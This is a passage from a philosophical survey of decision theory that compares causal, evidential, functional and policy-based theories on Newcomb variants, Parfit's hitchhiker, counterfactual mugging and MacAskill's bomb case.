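The theory's recommendations also change abruptly. If the past gives the agent a 99.99 per cent chance of making one particular choice, the theory follows CDT and recommends taking both boxes. If the past settles her choice completely, it recommends taking one. Kment replies that this is to be expected, because while both acts remain possible, learning that she could take one box gives no evidence about its contents. Under determinism, learning that she could take one box is equivalent to learning that she will, which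 makes it very likely that the box contains the million.

This explains the jump but does not remove the original difficulty. Suppose P is instead the proposition that the past gave Suzie a 99.99 per cent chance of lowering her hand, and the alternative is that it gave her an equally high chance of raising it. Bet 1 then loses almost exactly $1 on average and bet 2 gains almost exactly $1, but Kment's theory recommends bet 1. Anyone who thought bet 1 foolish in the original case because of its predictable loss will want a theory that also rejects it here.

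Conditioning on what is possible can also conflict with an agent's ordinary beliefs. In another of Kment's examples, an agent must assert or deny a deterministic law, L, and cares only about saying something true. There is a 60 per cent chance that L is true and the past makes her deny it, a 10 per cent chance that L is true and the past makes her assert it, and a 30 per cent chance that L is false and she could do either. Asserting L is possible only in the last two cases, so its value is 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. Denying L is possible only in the first and last cases, so its value is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. She should therefore deny L, although she thinks it is 70 per cent likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, since a case in which she cannot assert L is irrelevant to whether she should. The result is still strange, because the theory was motivated by the complaint that CDT makes people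 bet against laws they believe.

Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* suggests that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. Elga argues that no theory that evaluates acts by supposing them can both make the intuitively right bet on a set of deterministic laws and take two boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. Kment gives up two-boxing in some cases. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that Sandgren and Williamson's proposal preserves two-boxing in every case. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) tries to defend CDT by treating the laws as a predictor and letting the agent's credences change as her choice gives her evidence. That could answer Elga, but it would not help Suzie, because bet 1 dominates at every credence she might reach.

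### Entailment and computation

FDT's recommendation to Suzie is less clear. Nothing in 10 million BC computed or modelled her decision function, at least in any ordinary sense, so the remote past resembles the gene in the smoking case. If FDT treats the past like the gene, P stays fixed when she considers different outputs, and FDT recommends the losing bet.

The wording of P supports the opposite answer. P is about what the past and the laws determine, which is partly a matter of logic and not just a fact about the remote past. Suppose the past and the laws lead to a brain that runs Suzie's decision function in this situation. If that function returned "lower", they would determine that she lowers her hand, and P would be true. She could therefore hold both the past and the laws fixed, treat P as dependent on her function's output, and take bet 2. If the function actually returns "raise",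 it returns "lower" in no possible world, but FDT already has agents suppose impossible things. Suzie's choice therefore depends on a theory of logical counterfactuals, which FDT still lacks.

Even if the theory favours bet 2 here, a small change to the bet brings the problem back. Ahmed imagines laws on which the state of an electron in 10 million BC guarantees that Suzie now lowers her hand. Suppose that any other state guarantees that she raises it, and that she knows this. Billy now offers the same payoffs on the electron's state instead of on P, and she is as certain of the results as before. But the electron's state is an ordinary physical fact, and supposing that a function returned something else gives her no reason to suppose that the state was different. She would hold the state fixed, suppose that it led to a different act, and take the bet that is certain to lose.

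A defender of FDT could let the electron's state vary with the output, but would then need a reason not to let the gene vary in the smoking case. The idea of a shared algorithm does not provide that reason. Two machines that compute the same function agree because of a single mathematical fact, whereas the electron's state matches Suzie's act only because the laws of nature connect them.

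## Policies that ignore what the agent has observed

Suzie has to bet without seeing the electron. In other problems, the agent sees the fact connected to her choice before she acts. Theories that agree about this connection can still disagree about whether she should take what she sees into account.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor has put a million dollars in the second box if and only if he predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. She sees the million. Taking only that box will now get her $1,000,000, and taking both will get her $1,001,000. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, while FDT recommends taking only the second.

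The rule in the previous paragraph concerns her response to one particular observation, which is part of her policy and stays the same whatever the predictor goes on to show her. If he instead filled the box whenever he expected her to take one box, MacDermott and colleagues point out that she could decide to take one box if and only if the million is missing. If he predicted one box, she would see the million and take both, and if he predicted both, she would see no million and take one. Nobody could predict such an agent with 99 per cent accuracy.

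### Why choosing a policy is not enough

Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. Before she looks, an agent who would take both boxes whatever she saw can expect

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

An agent who would take one box on seeing the million, but would take the thousand if the million were missing, can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

Given the chance before the prediction, agents who follow CDT or EDT would therefore commit to leaving the thousand. An updateless agent does what she would have committed to doing, even if she never had that chance.

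Policy-based CDT does not give this result if the agent conditions on the full box in front of her. Her policy affects the probability that the box is full, but conditioning on a full box removes that effect from the calculation. A one-boxing policy is then worth $1,000,000 and a two-boxing policy $1,001,000, so she takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who conditions on her observations gets different advice about policies than about acts.

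An agent who ignores what she sees but still evaluates acts will also take both boxes. If she uses the credence p in a full box that she had before looking, she faces the original Newcomb problem, where taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every p. She will leave the $1,000 behind only if she evaluates policies and also stops conditioning on what she sees.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, the source of the robbery case, contains a less artificial example. A woman's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. She offers the only other driver nearby a large reward to take her home, but she can pay him only once they get there. She cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away.

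Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, that the reward is $1,000, and that the driver judges correctly 99 per cent of the time whether she would pay. If she would pay, she can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. If she would not, she can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Each figure is $1,000 less than it was for the transparent boxes, because this is the same problem with $1,000 taken off every outcome. Anyone who thinks that she should pay the driver but take both boxes needs a reason other than the payoffs, such as gratitude to someone who saved her life.

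Once she is home, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. In the desert, she can foresee that she will follow this advice, so she cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. The same happens under policy-based CDT if she conditions on having arrived home.

### The Curious Benefactor

In the hitchhiker's case, the agent who pays has received something in return. S. A. Barnett discusses a harder case, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009 as "counterfactual mugging". A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he will ask the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he will give her $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $5 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains the game and asks for the money.

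CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because the agent knows how the coin fell and has nothing to gain by paying. Policy-based CDT gives different advice depending on how one reads it. Her policy was in place before the toss. If she intervenes on it but keeps the coin fixed at tails, paying is worth −$5 and refusing is worth $0. If she treats the coin as though it could still land either way, then

U(pay) = 0.5 × (−$5) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50

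U(refuse) = $0.

Barnett adopts the second reading as a general rule. The agent should not condition on anything that happens between forming her policy and acting, even if she has seen it. She still uses the observation to find which act her policy requires, but not to choose the policy. Under this rule, if the psychologist asked for c dollars instead of $5, paying would be worth half of ($1,000,000 − c), so she should hand over any sum below a million in return for nothing.

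One worry is that a swindler could easily cheat such an agent by tossing a coin until it landed tails and then telling her the same story. Barnett replies that this would be a different problem, in which a policy of paying only ever loses money, so the theory recommends refusing. That is right if she can tell the two games apart. If she can't, she should pay when h × $499,997.50 is greater than (1 − h) × $5, where h is her credence before the toss that the game is honest. That holds when h is above about 1 in 100,000, but many strangers with such a story would deserve less trust than that.

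A more basic objection is that she gives up money for the sake of a world she knows is not actual. Barnett accepts this consequence and admits to having no compelling argument for it in the Benefactor's case, but argues for it from the case of the hitchhiker. Once home, an agent who does not condition on having got there still takes into account the possibility of dying in the desert, so she pays. The driver can foresee this and rescues her. She can therefore give reliable assurances without any special ability to bind herself, and making and keeping the promise is the best course her life could take.

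This supports paying the driver but not paying the Benefactor. The hitchhiker is alive because she is someone who pays, whereas the agent who saw tails gets nothing from her policy. Gauthier's later rule is less sweeping and would also save the hitchhiker. An agent who follows it pays the driver and leaves the thousand dollars in the transparent box, because in both cases she still does better than if she had never committed herself. But she does not pay the Benefactor $5 after seeing tails, since that would leave her worse off, and so she would not have received the million if the coin had landed heads. McClennen's resolute chooser can also pay the driver, because she can make her resolution in the desert, but she has no chance to make one before the Benefactor tosses his coin.

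### Meacham's initial credences

Meacham's cohesive theory sets aside much more than the coin. He was responding to the view that a theory's bad results do not count against it if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham thinks they do count, and wants agents to act as they would have bound themselves to act. According to Barnett, Meacham has the agent choose a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem she could ever face. Let C₁, C₂, … be the initial credence functions she thinks she might have had before she had any evidence. The value of a strategy π is

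Σ P(Cᵢ) Σ Cᵢ(o : π) · u(o),

where the second sum runs over outcomes o. The colon is deliberately ambiguous, so an evidential theorist can read it as conditioning on the strategy and a causal theorist as supposing it causally.

Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why initial credences should guide a choice made much later. Following Greene, Barnett argues that Newcomb's problem calls for reasoning from a time before the prediction, not from a state of ignorance. Policy-based CDT therefore keeps the agent's current credences about how the problem works.

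The two approaches can recommend different acts. Suppose that, besides the Benefactor, there might have been an eccentric who gives $1,000,000 to anyone he predicts would refuse the Benefactor. Let a be the agent's initial credence that she will meet the Benefactor and b her initial credence that she will meet the eccentric, and suppose that her strategy would influence both predictions. A strategy of paying is worth a × $499,997.50 and a strategy of refusing is worth b × $1,000,000, so Meacham's theory recommends paying only if a is more than about twice b. Under Barnett's theory, she can use her knowledge that she has met the Benefactor and pay. But Barnett's complaint about ignorance is then less persuasive, because his theory has her treat a coin that has landed tails as undecided, which also ignores evidence. The theories differ here in how much evidence the agent has to ignore, and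 Barnett's rule still needs a principled line between learning what the problem is and learning how it has turned out.

### The bomb

William MacAskill devised the best-known objection to updateless choice in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the prediction was that she would take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, and left a note explaining that the bomb is there because she was predicted to take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

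FDT recommends the left box. If the agent's function returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "left" too, so there would have been no bomb and she would have saved $100. Let L be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. A policy of taking the left box costs L/10²⁴ on average and a policy of taking the right box costs $100, so the left box is better unless L is more than $10²⁶. Barnett's rule also recommends the left box if the simulation was a copy of something that already implemented the agent's policy. If the predictor died before anything implemented that policy, the policy had no physical causal influence on the prediction, so policy-based CDT recommends the right box.

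CDT and EDT recommend the right box for an agent who knows that she is not the simulation. Requiring her choice to be ratifiable does not change this. She can see the bomb, and supposing that she has decided on the left box does not make her doubt that it is there, so only the right box is ratifiable.

| What the agent sees | Following the updateless policy, valued beforehand | Departing from it, valued beforehand | Following it, valued now | Departing from it, valued now |
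|---|---|---|---|---|
| The million | $990,010 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Her home | $989,010 | $10,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tails | $499,997.50 | $0 | −$5 | $0 |
| The bomb | −L/10²⁴ | −$100 | −L | −$100 |

MacAskill bases the objection on a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. Such a choice requires no theory of expected utility because it involves no uncertainty. MacAskill holds that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence. If a careful reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact, he thinks a similar principle about near-certainty would work just as well. He considers the recommendation to take the left box worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends.

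Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted that an FDT agent may do badly in the world she observes. Schwarz makes a similar complaint about the transparent boxes, where a CDT agent earns $1,000 more than an FDT agent would, whether the box she sees is empty or holds a million dollars.

### The defenders' reply

Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, replied in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that one should judge a choice by its expected utility under the prior, the probabilities that define the problem before the agent observes anything. The bomb story gives the predictor's error rate, which implies that things could have gone differently. At that rate, an agent who would take the left box ends up facing a bomb once in a trillion trillion times. Demski compares her to a gambler who accepts a bet at those odds and loses, which does not show that the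 bet was a mistake.

Demski adds that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to explain how agents come to be in it, and should judge the agents by how they do in the whole process. If the problem said only that one box holds a bomb and the other costs $100, FDT would also recommend the right box. Demski could accept Guaranteed Payoffs if it applied only to agents who were certain from the start. The agent in the bomb case was not certain from the start, because the predictor can err. If the predictor never erred, taking the left box with the bomb in it would be logically impossible, and the answer would depend on how one reasons about impossible choices.

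MacAskill objected to an earlier version of this reply on the grounds that the prior is sometimes out of date. Someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has discovered that she prefers hummus, should order hummus. Demski answers that an updateless agent would do so. A policy can specify a different order for each discovery she might make, and the best policy under the prior is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to like. Ignoring an observation when choosing a policy leaves her worse off only if someone else has responded to what she would do after making that observation.

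This is a good answer about sandwiches, but the comparison with the gambler is weaker because he has no choice left to make once he learns that he has lost, whereas the agent can still take the right box and live. The odds explain why she might have wanted to be someone who takes the left box, and MacAskill can agree with that. He proposes assessing acts, dispositions and everything else separately by their expected effects, so taking the left box can be a terrible act even if it comes from a good disposition. Demski thinks the levels should agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy, which selects the best acts. He points out that agents who follow CDT or EDT would often choose to switch to FDT for future problems, whereas agents who follow FDT would keep it. But a reason to adopt FDT for future problems is not necessarily a reason to use it when one can already see what is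 in the boxes.

### What the simulation saw

The original story does not specify whether the simulated agent also sees a bomb, and another commenter observed that the best policy depends on this. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the prediction depended only on what the agent does when the box is empty. The best policy is then to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb, so even an updateless agent survives. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) specifies that the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, in which case FDT again recommends the left box.

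If the simulation does see a bomb, an agent who sees one may be the simulation. Suppose she cares about the original's fate and divides her credence by generalised thirding. If her policy is to take the left box, the simulation always sees a bomb and the original hardly ever does, so she is almost certain that she is the simulation. Taking the left box saves the original $100, so the policy is ratifiable. If her policy is to take the right box, she has an even chance of being the original. Switching to the left box would risk her life to save $100, so this policy is ratifiable too. Ordinary CDT can therefore permit taking the left box, but only if the agent doubts that the bomb can hurt her. An agent who cares only about herself should take the right box, since the choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation.

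Another commenter suggested that someone who sees the bomb has probably been misinformed about the predictor. An updateless agent can allow for this in her prior. Let f be her initial credence that the bomb would be there whatever her policy. A policy of taking the left box then costs her at least f × L in expectation, so if L is $10,000,000, she should take the right box unless f is below 1 in 100,000. Few real agents could be that confident that a stranger's note is accurate. MacAskill's story stipulates away such doubts, so an updateless theory has to accept that she should take the left box.

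### Two separate disputes

None of these arguments relies on logical dependence. The driver reads the hitchhiker's face, which shows what she is disposed to do, so the link between her policy and her rescue is an ordinary causal one. Demski makes the same point about the bomb, which one can write as a single-player game. FDT then recommends the strategy with the highest expected payoff at the start of the game, while CDT recommends the strategy that is also best from every later point, including points the player will almost never reach. Neither standard involves supposing anything impossible.

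A causal theory can therefore be updateless. Under Barnett's theory, an agent leaves the thousand dollars, pays the Benefactor and takes the left box, but defects against a twin whose designer independently wrote the same program.

A logical theory can also condition on what the agent observes. In FDT's usual formula, the observation is an input to the function whose output she sets. It identifies which output she is choosing, but she does not condition on it. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateful version in which she does, and know of no earlier statement of it. In this version she evaluates her act instead of her policy and reverses the arrow between them, so that her choice of act has logical effects on the policy and, through it, on any copies. She still cooperates with her twin, whose choice she has not seen, but she takes both boxes when she sees the million and the right-hand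 box when she sees the bomb. Unlike EDT, which recommends paying when the letter about termites arrives, she refuses, because the termites do not depend on her function.

The bomb case is therefore an objection to Barnett's causal theory as well as to FDT, at least when the simulation came from the agent's policy, but not to the updateful version of FDT. Both versions of FDT, unlike Barnett's theory, have the difficulty of supposing that a function had a different output.
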